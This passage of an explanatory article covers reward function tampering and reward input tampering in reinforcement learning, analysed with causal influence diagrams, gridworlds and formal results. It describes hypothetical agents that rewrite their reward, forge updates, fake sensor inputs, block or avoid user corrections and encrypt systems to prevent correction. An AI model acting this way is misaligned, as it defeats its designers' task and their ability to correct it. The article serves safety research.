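# Reward function tampering and reward input tampering in causal influence diagrams

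## Reward processes and how causal influence diagrams represent them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by scoring what it does. At each step the agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and over time it shifts towards behaviour that brings a larger total. The designers choose the reward so that a high total should accompany success at a task, such as winning a game or assembling a part correctly. Reward tampering is a failure in which the agent raises its reward by interfering with whatever produces it, and the task may never get done.

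*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides reward tampering into two kinds. In reward function tampering, the agent improperly influences the program or model that turns information about the world into a reward. In reward input tampering, it distorts the information that this program or model receives. Both target the reward process, which is everything that produces the agent's reward: the sensors, the program or model that scores their data, and any updates a user makes to it. To distinguish the two kinds, the paper represents the reward function and its input as separate nodes in a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows what an agent can affect, what it knows and what earns it reward.

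### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t, the environment is in a state S_t and the agent chooses an action A_t. A transition function T(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t) gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent receives a reward R_t in each state. An episode of length m has states S_1 to S_m and actions A_1 to A_{m−1}. The agent looks for a policy π(A_t | S_t), a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

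A small gridworld, a board on which the agent moves from cell to cell, serves Everitt and colleagues as a running example. Three rocks and one diamond lie on the board, and some of the cells form a goal area. The agent pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it from the neighbouring cell. The reward at time t is

R_t = (number of diamonds in the goal area) − (number of rocks in the goal area).

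The agent receives this reward at every step, so moving the diamond to the goal area sooner increases the total. Suppose an episode has ten states and the diamond enters the goal area in the eighth and stays there. The agent collects 1 in each of the last three states, for a total of 3. If it also lets a rock into the goal area in the last state, that state yields 0 and the total falls to 2. The agent can't change the scoring in this plain version of the game, so the best policy is to bring the diamond in quickly and leave the rocks outside.

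An MDP assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action (the Markov property) and that the transition probabilities stay the same over time. The modeller decides how much the state includes. It may be the positions of dirt and furniture for a robot vacuum cleaner or, in principle, the physical state of the entire universe for an agent acting in the wider world. A state that broad includes the computer that calculates the reward, which the agent might alter. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) drops the usual assumption of a fixed reward function for this reason.

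The MDP framework also takes for granted that a designer can attach a number to each state in such a way that maximising the numbers completes the task. The theory of reward tampering starts by doubting this, and so it needs two rewards where the textbook has one. The observed reward is the number the agent receives. The intended reward is the number it would receive if the reward matched the designer's task. Both come from a single function R with an adjustable parameter. The parameter Θ^R_t stands for the implemented reward function, the program or model in place at time t, and Θ^R_∗ stands for the intended one:

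- observed reward: R_t = R(S_t; Θ^R_t)
- intended reward: R^∗_t = R(S_t; Θ^R_∗)

In the gridworld, one can think of the parameter as a pair of weights, +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. In the plain version, the implemented weights are the intended ones and never change, so the observed reward always equals the intended reward.

### Partial observation and the reward chain

So far the reward function has had direct access to the state, but real reward functions seldom do. They use a camera image, a GPS reading or a log file, and the agent usually has no better access. A partially observed MDP (POMDP) represents this by placing an observation O_t between the state and everything that uses it. The observation function, which has its own parameter Θ^O_t, relates the observation to the state: O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t). Since one observation may leave out something important, a good policy in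 a POMDP uses the whole history of observations and actions, and a reward function may do so too. The agent and the reward function could have separate sensors, but in the simplest models they share one.

Everitt and colleagues treat a changeable reward function and a changeable observation function in separate models before combining them. If the reward depends only on the latest observation, the two compose into a chain:

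R_t = R(O(S_t; Θ^O_t); Θ^R_t)

An action can affect this chain at the state S_t, the observation function Θ^O_t or the reward function Θ^R_t. Suppose a camera films the goal area, the reward program counts what the camera shows, and the area currently holds two rocks and no diamonds.

| What the agent changes | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | −2 |
| The state S: it pushes the rocks out and the diamond in | 1 | 1 |
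| The observation function Θ^O: it covers the lens, so that the count is zero | 0 | −2 |
| The reward function Θ^R: it flips the weight on rocks from −1 to +1 | 2 | −2 |

All three interventions raise the observed reward, and flipping the weight raises it most, but only moving the objects raises the intended reward. An agent that maximises observed reward therefore has no reason to prefer moving the objects, and a designer who monitors only the observed reward would rank the outcomes in the wrong order. Changes to Θ^O and Θ^R can also be innocent, as when a robot turns its head or a user corrects the reward function, so the chain shows where tampering can occur but does not yet define it.

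### Nodes and arrows

Causal influence diagrams combine the influence diagram, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed for decision analysis, with Judea Pearl's causal graph, in which an arrow means that changing one variable can change another. The result is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the same node. A quantity that changes over time therefore needs a separate node for each time step.

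Square nodes are the agent's decisions. Diamond-shaped nodes are utilities, whose expected sum the agent maximises, and here they hold the rewards. Round nodes are chance nodes and hold everything else. A solid arrow into a round or diamond-shaped node stands for causal influence. A dotted arrow into a square node is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it decides. A policy can depend only on nodes that have a dotted arrow into the decision, so a modeller represents the agent's ignorance of a node by leaving out that arrow.

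In the causal influence diagram of an MDP with three states, solid arrows run from each state and action to the next state, and from each state to its reward. Dotted arrows run from S_1 to A_1 and from S_2 to A_2, showing what the agent knows when it acts. If the agent does not know the reward function, the modeller adds a round node Θ^R with solid arrows to the rewards and no dotted arrow to the actions. A_2 then needs dotted arrows from the earlier states, actions and rewards, because these provide evidence about Θ^R. In a POMDP, the dotted arrows come from the observations, because the agent cannot access the states directly.

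In a diagram of the reward chain, three routes lead from the first action to the next reward:

- A_1 → S_2 → O_2 → R_2
- A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2
- A_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter on their work, colours the route through the state green and the route through the reward function red. The agent earns reward on the green route by moving rocks and diamonds, and on the red route by changing what the reward function rewards.

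A utility node need not correspond to a physical signal. Many systems are trained first and then run with frozen parameters, receiving no reward after deployment. In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues concede that the agent's utility is then "a kind of fiction". They keep the utility node because such a system still acts as if it were maximising its training reward, and modelling it that way predicts its behaviour. The approach suits questions about what a capable agent stands to gain, but is less suited to mistakes that come from limited reasoning or to a system that breaks and stops pursuing any goal.

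### Two rules for reading a diagram

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Two rules connect these conditions to the graph.

According to the first, influencing a node X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a utility node. Influence travels only forward along arrows, while evidence travels both ways. Wet ground is a sign of rain, but wetting the ground does not make it rain. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn. He would like to control the weather, which affects his grass, but no path leads from his sprinkler to the weather. The grass does lie on a path from the sprinkler, and keeping it green can be his goal.

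The second rule applies when every directed path from X to a utility node passes through the agent's own later actions. In that case, the only instrumental goal the agent can have for X is to make X more informative about some other node. For example, if a robot's reward depends directly on where the diamonds are, cleaning its dirty lens increases reward because the robot then steers better. A doctored image would not increase reward, since it would mislead only the robot. But if the reward function uses the same camera, an arrow runs directly from O_2 to R_2, bypassing the robot's later actions. The rule then no longer applies, and a doctored image may increase reward.

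This rule comes from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), which separates incentives for direct control from incentives for information. In its example, a system recommends a calorie intake from a fitness tracker's step count, with the aim of improving the user's fitness. More physical activity would improve fitness directly, while better tracker firmware would help only by making the step count a more accurate indicator of activity, which would improve the recommendation. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone is no use to the system, because it adds no information.

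Both rules can exclude an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, so a path is a reason to investigate. An arrow from X to Y means that Y can depend on X, but the probabilities of Y may be the same for every value of X. Suppose the implemented reward function already gives the highest possible reward in every state. The path A_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2 is still on the diagram, but the agent gains nothing by changing Θ^R.

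The absence of a path is a much stronger finding than the presence of one, but it depends on the diagram being accurate, because each missing arrow is a factual claim about the system. If a modeller forgets that the reward program runs on a computer within the agent's reach, the graph will have no tampering path, and applying the rules to it will show no tampering incentive. Designers have some advantage in getting the diagram right, since many of the arrows follow from their own choices about the agent and its objective.

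### The instrumental control incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal counterpart to the first rule. Its definition uses a structural causal influence model, which contains slightly more than a graph. Every node except the decision is a deterministic function of its parents and its own random term, and the decision has no function until the agent selects a policy. Because the randomness is confined to those terms, one can hold them fixed, change one thing and recompute the rest.

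Let D be the decision, pa_D the information available when the agent makes it, and U the total utility. Write X_d for the value that X would take if the decision were d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if X took that value while everything else followed the decision the agent really made. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in the context pa_D if, for all optimal policies π∗,

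E_π∗[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E_π∗[U | pa_D].

The formula does not specify which d to try. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier version, which states that one alternative decision is enough. More intuitively, we can split the decision into two copies, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive is present if the copy that works through X affects utility.

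The main safety example in *Agent Incentives* is a content recommender. It chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together determine the number of clicks. In an invented numerical case, a political post polarises the user and gets a click with probability 0.5, but would get one with probability only 0.3 if the user had stayed calm. An apolitical post leaves the user calm and gets a click with probability 0.4. The optimal policy is to show the political post, which gives 0.5 expected clicks. If the user saw that post but had the opinions that the apolitical post would have produced, expected clicks would fall to 0.3. Because the two expected values differ, there is, by definition, an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

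If one number changes, so that the political post gets 0.5 from both calm and polarised readers, the incentive disappears. The recommender still polarises people because the political post remains its best choice, but the polarisation is now a side effect, which the definition excludes. A system can therefore pass an analysis of incentives and still do a lot of harm.

Both variants have the same graph, so the graphical criterion can only determine which incentives a diagram admits, meaning those that arise under some set of functions compatible with the graph. A diagram with one decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from D through X to a utility node. If no path runs from D to X, the decision cannot alter X, so X_d equals X. If no path runs from X to a utility node, altering X leaves utility unchanged. In either case the two expectations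 are equal, so there is no incentive. Conversely, Everitt and colleagues show how to construct, for any graph with such a path, functions under which the incentive exists, so no test based on the graph alone could rule out more.

Requiring a path from the decision improved on earlier work, which considered only whether an agent would benefit from being given control over a variable. Carey and colleagues observe that, by that standard, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it has no means of bringing this about. The newer concept also differs from intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, though it finds that the two concepts share their graphical criteria.

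The criterion also suggests changing the objective to remove the unwanted path. Designers could reward the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. Altering the user's opinions would then not increase its reward, but choosing posts that suit the user still would. This works only if the model accurately predicts what the user would click on with their original opinions, and its predictions don't reflect the influence of earlier posts.

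The criterion determines only whether an incentive exists, so it cannot compare the strength of two incentives. It also covers a single decision, whereas an agent in an MDP makes many. One can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, but then one cannot tell which action an incentive belongs to. Alternatively, one can analyse a single action and hold the others fixed. *MONA* (2025) compares incentives action by action for a training method in which the agent optimises its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas the MONA agent's incentives end with the current step. Those incentives include the approval itself, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends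 this family of models to agents with costly or limited memory by representing how memories form, which POMDPs leave out by assuming rational beliefs.

The single-decision criterion can also mislead because it holds the rest of the system fixed. In an actor-critic design, an actor chooses actions and a critic, which has learned to predict the reward, scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path leads to that score through the state of the world, so by the criterion the actor has no incentive to control the state. Yet the actor behaves as if it had one, because the critic has learned which actions lead to rewarding states. Everitt and colleagues therefore restrict the criterion to cases where no other part of the system adapts to the change under study.

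## Reward function tampering: changing how states are scored

Designers often need the implemented reward function, Θ^R_t, to change while the agent is running. A user who sees a robot earning reward for the wrong thing will want to correct the function, and a good design allows this. A definition of reward function tampering therefore has to distinguish improper from proper influence on Θ^R_t. Inspecting the change is not enough, because a user and an agent could make the same edit.

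### The conditions in the definition

Designers usually expect the reward function they install to match the intended one, Θ^R_∗, as long as certain conditions hold, such as that only the user edits the program and that the user's corrections reach it. Everitt and colleagues call these the intended-RF (reward function) conditions. By their definition, an agent tampers with its reward function when it influences the implemented function by breaking these conditions.

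Tampering requires both influencing the reward function and breaking a condition. A robot that prompts a correction by showing its user a poor result influences the function but leaves the conditions intact, so it is not tampering. If a robot cuts the cable that carries corrections after the user has sent the last one, it breaks a condition but does not affect the function, so this is not tampering either.

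The definition also covers an agent that avoids a correction. Influencing a variable means making it differ from what it would otherwise have been, even if its value stays the same. Suppose the implemented reward function wrongly rewards rocks and the user is about to fix it. If the agent disconnects the receiver that would deliver the fix, the code stays the same, but tomorrow's function differs from the corrected one that would have been in place. A test that detects only edits would miss this, but would flag the user's correction if it went through.

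In the first version of their paper, from 2019, Everitt and colleagues classified changes by their source. An agent tampers when it earns reward by making the objective fit reality instead of making reality fit the objective. Changes that come from the user are corrections, and all others are accidents. This classification works well for rewritten code but less well for blocked corrections, where there is no change to classify. Everitt and colleagues handled that case in the 2019 version by separately requiring that the agent have no incentive to prevent updates. The later definition covers both cases.

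### A decision process with a changeable reward function

To put tampering on a diagram, the modeller splits the full state of an MDP into two parts, the reward parameter Θ^R_t and everything else, S_t. Three relations then describe one time step:

- the world: T(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t)
- the reward function: P(Θ^R_{t+1} | Θ^R_t, S_t, A_t, Θ^R_∗)
- the reward: R_t = R(S_t; Θ^R_t)

The second line is the update distribution. It depends on Θ^R_t because a reward function normally persists from one step to the next. It depends on S_t and A_t because the agent may be able to change the function, and whether it can may depend on where it is. It depends on Θ^R_∗ because the user corrects the function with the intended task in mind. The first function, Θ^R_1, depends only on Θ^R_∗ because the designer writes it with that task in mind, though the designer may get it wrong.

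The first line omits Θ^R_t because the model assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This is reasonable for a robot whose reward program nobody else reads, but Everitt and colleagues point to an exception in open-source game theory, which studies players who can read one another's code. Such a player might change its own reward function to make a credible deal, and the change would affect the world directly.

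In the causal influence diagram, the intended path from the first action to the next reward is A_1 → S_2 → R_2. The path through the reward function is A_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2. Θ^R_2 also affects R_3 through Θ^R_3, so a single act of tampering can raise the reward at every later step. It can't raise the reward at the step when the agent acts, because A_1 has no arrow to Θ^R_1 or R_1.

When an agent honestly asks for feedback, it can also affect its reward through Θ^R_2, because the answer may change the reward function. The designer's conditions determine which uses of this path are tampering.

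Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. They make an exception for a reward function that already gives maximal reward in every state, because rewriting it could not increase the reward. But if the user is about to replace that function with one that distinguishes good states from bad, the agent could lose reward and so can gain by preventing the replacement. The incentive to tamper disappears only if the reward would stay maximal at every future step, including after any correction.

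### Rocks, diamonds and parameter tiles

The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld makes this concrete with two reward parameters that sit on the board as tiles:

R_t = Θ^R_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ^R_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and it flips when the agent walks onto its tile. Another tile represents the user and corrects the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

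| In the goal area | Θ^R_diamond | Θ^R_rock | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One diamond | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| One diamond, one rock | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| One diamond, one rock | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |

With both parameters at +1, a diamond and a rock in the goal area give the agent an observed reward of 2 per step, while the intended function gives 0. If the agent leaves the intended parameters unchanged and brings only a diamond, the observed and intended rewards are both 1. An agent that maximises observed reward therefore does best to flip the rock parameter and push everything it can into the goal area.

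In the second row of the table, the agent has already flipped the rock parameter, but the observed and intended rewards still agree because there is no rock in the goal area. Comparing the two rewards would not reveal the tampering until the first rock arrived, even with a monitor that knew the intended reward of every state the agent had visited.

The agent gains from the detour only if enough time remains. Suppose it has just brought in the diamond and ten rewarded states remain. If it stops, it collects 10. If it spends four of those states flipping the rock parameter and fetching a rock, it collects 1 in each of the four and 2 in each of the other six, for a total of 16. Its intended reward falls from 10 to 4. In general, with n states left and a detour of k states, tampering yields 2n − k and stopping yields n, so tampering yields more reward whenever k is smaller than n. An agent may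 therefore not tamper in a short episode even though it would in a longer one.

The user tile illustrates the other half of the definition. Suppose the designer has set both parameters to +1 by mistake, and the goal area holds one diamond and one rock. The agent earns 2 per step. Once the user corrects the rock parameter, the reward drops to 0, and it rises only to 1 after the agent pushes the rock out. The agent therefore gains by avoiding the correction. If the designer's conditions include that the user can correct the function, avoiding the correction is tampering, even though the agent never touches a parameter tile. Accepting the correction changes Θ^R_t more than avoiding it does, but is not tampering.

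### Three examples on the diagram

The reward parameters are plainly visible in the gridworld. Everitt and colleagues also give examples from software and biology, in which tampering affects the reward function at different points.

The example that best fits the diagram is a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer. The agent works out how to design its own update, replacing the reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. Normally, the update depends on Θ^R_∗ because the manufacturer knows what the task is. The forged update removes that dependence, so the agent chooses Θ^R_{t+1}. This is an attack on the update distribution, and the designer would probably agree that it breaks a condition.

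The second example is half real. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by performing particular sequences of moves. An intelligent agent could use it to maximise its score directly, though the example supposes such an agent and does not report one. The early moves only arrange things within the game, so they belong to S_t, and the last ones reach the scoring code. The route is therefore longer than in the other cases: A_1 → S_2 → Θ^R_3 → R_3. An observer who watched only for direct access to the reward program would see ordinary button presses until the end. (If the injected code merely writes a large number into the score counter, it overwrites the reward itself, and whether that counts as changing the function depends on where the modeller draws the boundary.)

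In the real example, James Olds and Peter Milner placed electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains in 1954. The rats became addicted to pressing a button that triggered the stimulation, and forgot to eat and sleep. On the diagram, the current acts on Θ^R_t, the brain's scoring of states, so pressing is rewarding whether or not the rat is hungry. This example fits the definition less closely, because the experimenters installed the electrodes and the rats only used them. A rat also has no designer who could have said when its feelings of reward should track food and rest, unless one gives evolution that role. The case shows how strongly such a shortcut can attract an agent, but it is a poor guide to applying the definition.

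Another hypothetical case in the 2019 version combines rewriting the reward function with resistance to correction. A reinforcement learning program that administers a computer system detects that one variable in memory correlates almost perfectly with its reward. It can raise its reward far beyond the normal range by changing this variable. It then starts encrypting the system with its own secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again. The encryption adds no immediate reward, but it protects future reward by blocking later corrections. In the diagram, this cuts the influence of Θ^R_∗ on every future Θ^R_t.

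### Why the decision process cannot identify tampering

According to Everitt and colleagues, one cannot determine from a standard MDP whether an agent tampers with its reward function. When the full state (S_t, Θ^R_t) includes the reward parameter Θ^R_t, the reward is a fixed function of the full state, and the agent cannot change that function. Stepping on a parameter tile is then a transition to a state with better prospects, just like opening a door with a diamond behind it.

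Suppose two designers build the same board. One wants the agent to collect diamonds and sees the parameter tiles as an unintended flaw. The other is making a puzzle in which finding the switch is part of the challenge. The two games have the same states, actions, transitions, rewards and optimal policy, but the agent's behavior counts as tampering only in the first, because the designers' intentions differ. No method that looks only at the MDP could distinguish the games. To make this distinction, the model with a modifiable reward function adds a boundary between Θ^R_t and the rest of the state, an intended reward function, and the conditions for matching it.

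This makes tampering relative to a designer, which seems right for a concept about violating a designer's wishes. But what counts as tampering then depends heavily on how well the designer states the conditions. Suppose the condition is that nobody edits the file containing the reward function. An agent that alters a software library used by the file changes the implemented function without editing the file, so by the letter of the condition it has not tampered. A vague condition, such as "the system operates normally", can make too much count as tampering, because after any surprising result someone can say that the system was not operating normally. If the designer states no conditions, an outside auditor has no standard to apply.

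Even when every condition holds, a reward function may still fail to match Θ^R_∗ because it contained a mistake from the start. An agent that exploits the mistake is gaming the function, not tampering with it. If the conditions require the user to be well informed, an agent that misleads its user into making a bad correction violates them, although the corrupted feedback also raises separate problems.

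### Agents that edit their own goals

Concern about reward function tampering predates its analysis with causal influence diagrams. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, while designing a theoretical machine that can rewrite all of its own software. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the machine as starting with some ordinary problem-solving code and a program that searches for proofs. It may replace any part of this software, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that doing so now leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. Utility is typically the expected sum of the machine's rewards over the rest of its life.

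Such a machine could in principle replace its utility function with a bogus one that promises huge rewards in the near future. Schmidhuber argues that it will not, because it must first prove that the replacement is useful according to its *present* utility function. A bogus function would score poorly by that standard, however well it scored by its own. The drawback is that the machine must also pass over any improvement that it cannot prove useful.

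The safeguard protects the formula that adds up the rewards, but not the rewards themselves, which arrive as inputs. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the machine does best by becoming dumb, such as when the task is to repeat a single action that activates a pleasure centre. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, in full agreement with its current utility function.

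Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected to making reward the goal, because reinforcement learning agents aim to maximize expected reward and humans have different goals. Dewey proposed value learners, which start out not knowing their utility function and learn it from what the designer specifies as evidence. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, asked whether an agent whose utility function keeps it from deluding itself might edit that function to allow self-delusion. He proved that it would not if it modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases value as judged by its current utility function.

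Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that whether an agent will modify its own utility function depends on how it evaluates its future. In their model of utility modification, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function u_{t+1} it will have at the next step. A parallel model lets the agent choose its next policy instead. Both models deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time. Three kinds of agent behave quite differently in these models.

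| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to changing its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in place at that time | Its present policy | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The current one | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The current one | The policy that its modified self would follow | Avoids harmful changes |

The paper's example of reward function tampering is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface also lets the agent set its own utility function, and it chooses one that returns 1 in every situation. Utilities in the model lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later steps, so no policy can have a value above 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The constant function reaches this maximum, which is 10 when γ = 0.9, no matter what happens on the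 board. After that, the agent only has to prevent anyone from restoring the old function.

A realistic agent would reject the same edit. It predicts that its later self would have no reason to play well, and it scores the resulting games with its current reward function. The proof generalises this argument. Suppose an optimal agent handed control to a policy that played worse after some possible observation. By the original function, the handover would have a strictly lower expected value than keeping the present policy, so it would not be optimal. By induction, every later policy also acts optimally by the original function, at least in the situations that the agent actually reaches. Hibbard had shown only that *some* optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. This holds even for the ignorant agent, which may still damage its own circuitry by accident because it assigns the same value to modifying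 itself as to leaving itself unmodified.

Under the 2021 definition, however, the realistic agent avoids only one form of tampering. If its original utility function is wrong, it will resist the designers' attempts to correct the function, which can also be tampering. The 2016 theorems don't cover this case because only the agent can change the function in their model. Scoring the future with the current function still became the basis of the main remedy, current-function optimisation. Later variants of this remedy differ in how they treat expected corrections.

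The 2016 paper counted a change as self-modification only if it altered the agent's own policy or utility function. The paper notes in a footnote that its theorems do not stop the agent from modifying the chessboard program to give high reward without a win. This is a serious gap for the chess agent, whose utility function simply reads off the latest reward, because the agent can keep that function intact and corrupt the program that supplies the reward. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, took a step towards closing the gap by placing the agent inside its environment. They drew a causal graph in which the agent's next policy depends on its current policy, the state and its latest action, and they noted that an agent might indirectly modify its own reward function by acting on the world. The later diagrams give the reward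 function its own node, Θ^R_t. In those diagrams, an agent that rewrites the chess program's rule for awarding points is tampering with its reward function, even though the program runs outside the agent.

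## Reward input tampering: falsifying what the reward function is told

An agent can leave the reward function as the designer wrote it and still earn reward without doing the task, by controlling the information the function receives. For instance, a chess agent that can't rewrite the scoring program could send it a false board position, which the program would then score by the correct rules.

Every implemented reward function relies on an assumed relationship between its input and the facts that matter for the task. A program that counts diamonds in a camera image works only if a diamond in the image means a diamond in the goal area. Some variation is harmless, and designers allow for it. Everitt and colleagues define reward input tampering as an agent changing this relationship, written Θ^O_t at time t, beyond its intended range of variation.

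Under this definition, tampering need not increase the reward. A robot that smears mud over its lens has tampered with the input even if it receives less reward afterwards. Tampering becomes a problem when it yields more reward than the task. One of the paper's four examples is real. People build increasingly realistic virtual reality headsets, partly to make their own brains respond as if they were in a more interesting place. The other three examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate the concept but provide little evidence of how often agents behave this way.

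*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a study of how neural networks might learn to care for others, treats both falsifying a report and hiding an observation as input tampering.

### Why the definition refers to the task

Suppose a robot has to bring a diamond into the goal area, but instead props up a photograph of a diamond there in front of the camera. The camera still works, and the image shows whatever is in front of the lens. If Θ^O_t described how the image depends on the full physical state of the world, the trick would not change its value, because the photograph is part of that state, and so the robot would not have tampered with anything.

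Everitt and colleagues avoid this result by relating the observation only to the task-relevant features of the state, here the positions of the diamonds and rocks. Removing a diamond from the goal area normally changes the image, but with the photograph in place, the image stays the same wherever the diamonds are. In a footnote, they give a rough test of the relationship, which is the effect that changing a task-relevant feature at an earlier step would have on the reward function's input.

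In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter treated the question as a modelling choice. They mentioned an earlier proposal by Hutter in which the state is the position of every atom in the universe and the observation is the part that the agent observes. The photograph then belongs to the state. They mostly preferred a looser reading, in which the observation is the part of the world that directly affects the information in the agent's sensors, which would include the photograph. The later definition gives a reason for the looser reading, but it requires the designer to know which features matter. This is easy with diamonds but much harder with a task such as keeping a patient healthy.

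Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover the photograph trick by ordinary experiment. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes their example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The agent's reward is the number that its camera reads, but its past experience is equally consistent with the reward following the display or the camera. To find out which, the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward matches the paper, so it then tries to maximise the number in front of the camera. The argument assumes that the agent has no strong prior belief that the reward follows the display, and that it can run the test without risking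 much reward.

Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of a designer who rewards an agent for putting an apricot on a plate and intends this to be the only effective way to obtain the reward signal. A more capable agent has other ways to produce the same signal, so the relationship between task and input may hold throughout testing with a weak agent and fail once a stronger one replaces it.

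### The observation function on the diagram

To study input tampering separately, the modeller keeps the reward function fixed and lets the observation function change according to

P(Θ^O_{t+1} | Θ^O_t, S_t, A_t).

An alteration persists, and whether the agent can make one may depend on where the agent is, as in the model of a changeable reward function. But this model has no intended parameter Θ^O_∗ and no user who corrects Θ^O_t towards it. Instead, the designer supplies a permitted range, which the graph does not show.

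The tampering path is A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2. The agent's first action changes the observation function, which then produces a different observation from the same state S_2. The reward function scores that observation correctly by its own rules. The intended path is A_1 → S_2 → O_2 → R_2. Both paths pass through O_2, so if a fake diamond and a real one produce the same image, a reward function that uses only the image gives them the same reward.

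Writers on wireheading, a common name for an agent's manipulation of its own reward, often do not separate tampering through Θ^O from tampering through Θ^R. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), for example, describes wireheading both as interference with how rewards are "computed or observed" and as tampering with the observation channel. In the diagram, computing the reward is part of Θ^R, while observing the world is part of Θ^O.

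### Four fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues adapt the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld to illustrate this path. The agent and the reward function now receive only a view of the four cells above and to the right of the agent. The reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles alter the view. Each visit to the first adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible cells, and each visit to the second adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth, all of them disappear.

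The table gives the observed reward when the agent's view covers the goal area.

| Fake diamonds on the lens | Real diamonds in the goal area | Observed reward per step | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, over an empty cell | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

With four fakes in place, the agent earns 4 per step whether or not it has done the task, so the real diamond no longer affects the reward. Doing the task without fakes would earn it at most 1 per step, since the board has only one diamond. The agent still has to walk to the goal area, because the reward function counts diamonds only there.

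From its starting position, the agent can push the diamond into the goal area in two moves, one up and one to the right. In an episode of 20 states, it then earns 1 in each of the last 18, for a total of 18. If collecting four fakes and walking to the goal area takes ten moves, the agent earns 4 in each of the last ten states, for a total of 40. Tampering would still earn more than pushing the diamond if it took 15 moves, for a total of 20, but not if it took 16.

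Adding a fake rock earns the agent nothing, but it also counts as tampering because it takes Θ^O_t outside its intended range. An agent that explores the board at random will therefore sometimes tamper without gaining from it, so a single instance of tampering does not prove that the agent has learned to profit from it.

### The delusion box

The idea of an agent that controls its own input is older than the diagrams. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied it with a hypothetical device called the delusion box, which sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action a^e_t and a program d_t for the box to run. The environment sends out an observation o^e_t, and the agent receives the box's output, o_t = d_t(o^e_t). At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

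Ring and Orseau compared four idealised agents, which plan perfectly given their beliefs and differ in what they value and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal | Sets the reward to its maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal | Produces the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal |
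| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

The argument for the reinforcement-learning agent compares two bounds. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to the existence of the box, and r̄ the average reward that it expects without using it. Setting the reward to 1 is worth at least P, since it works if the box exists. Ignoring the box is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which allows for perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will use the box once the lower bound for using it exceeds the upper bound for ignoring it:

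P > 1/(2 − r̄)

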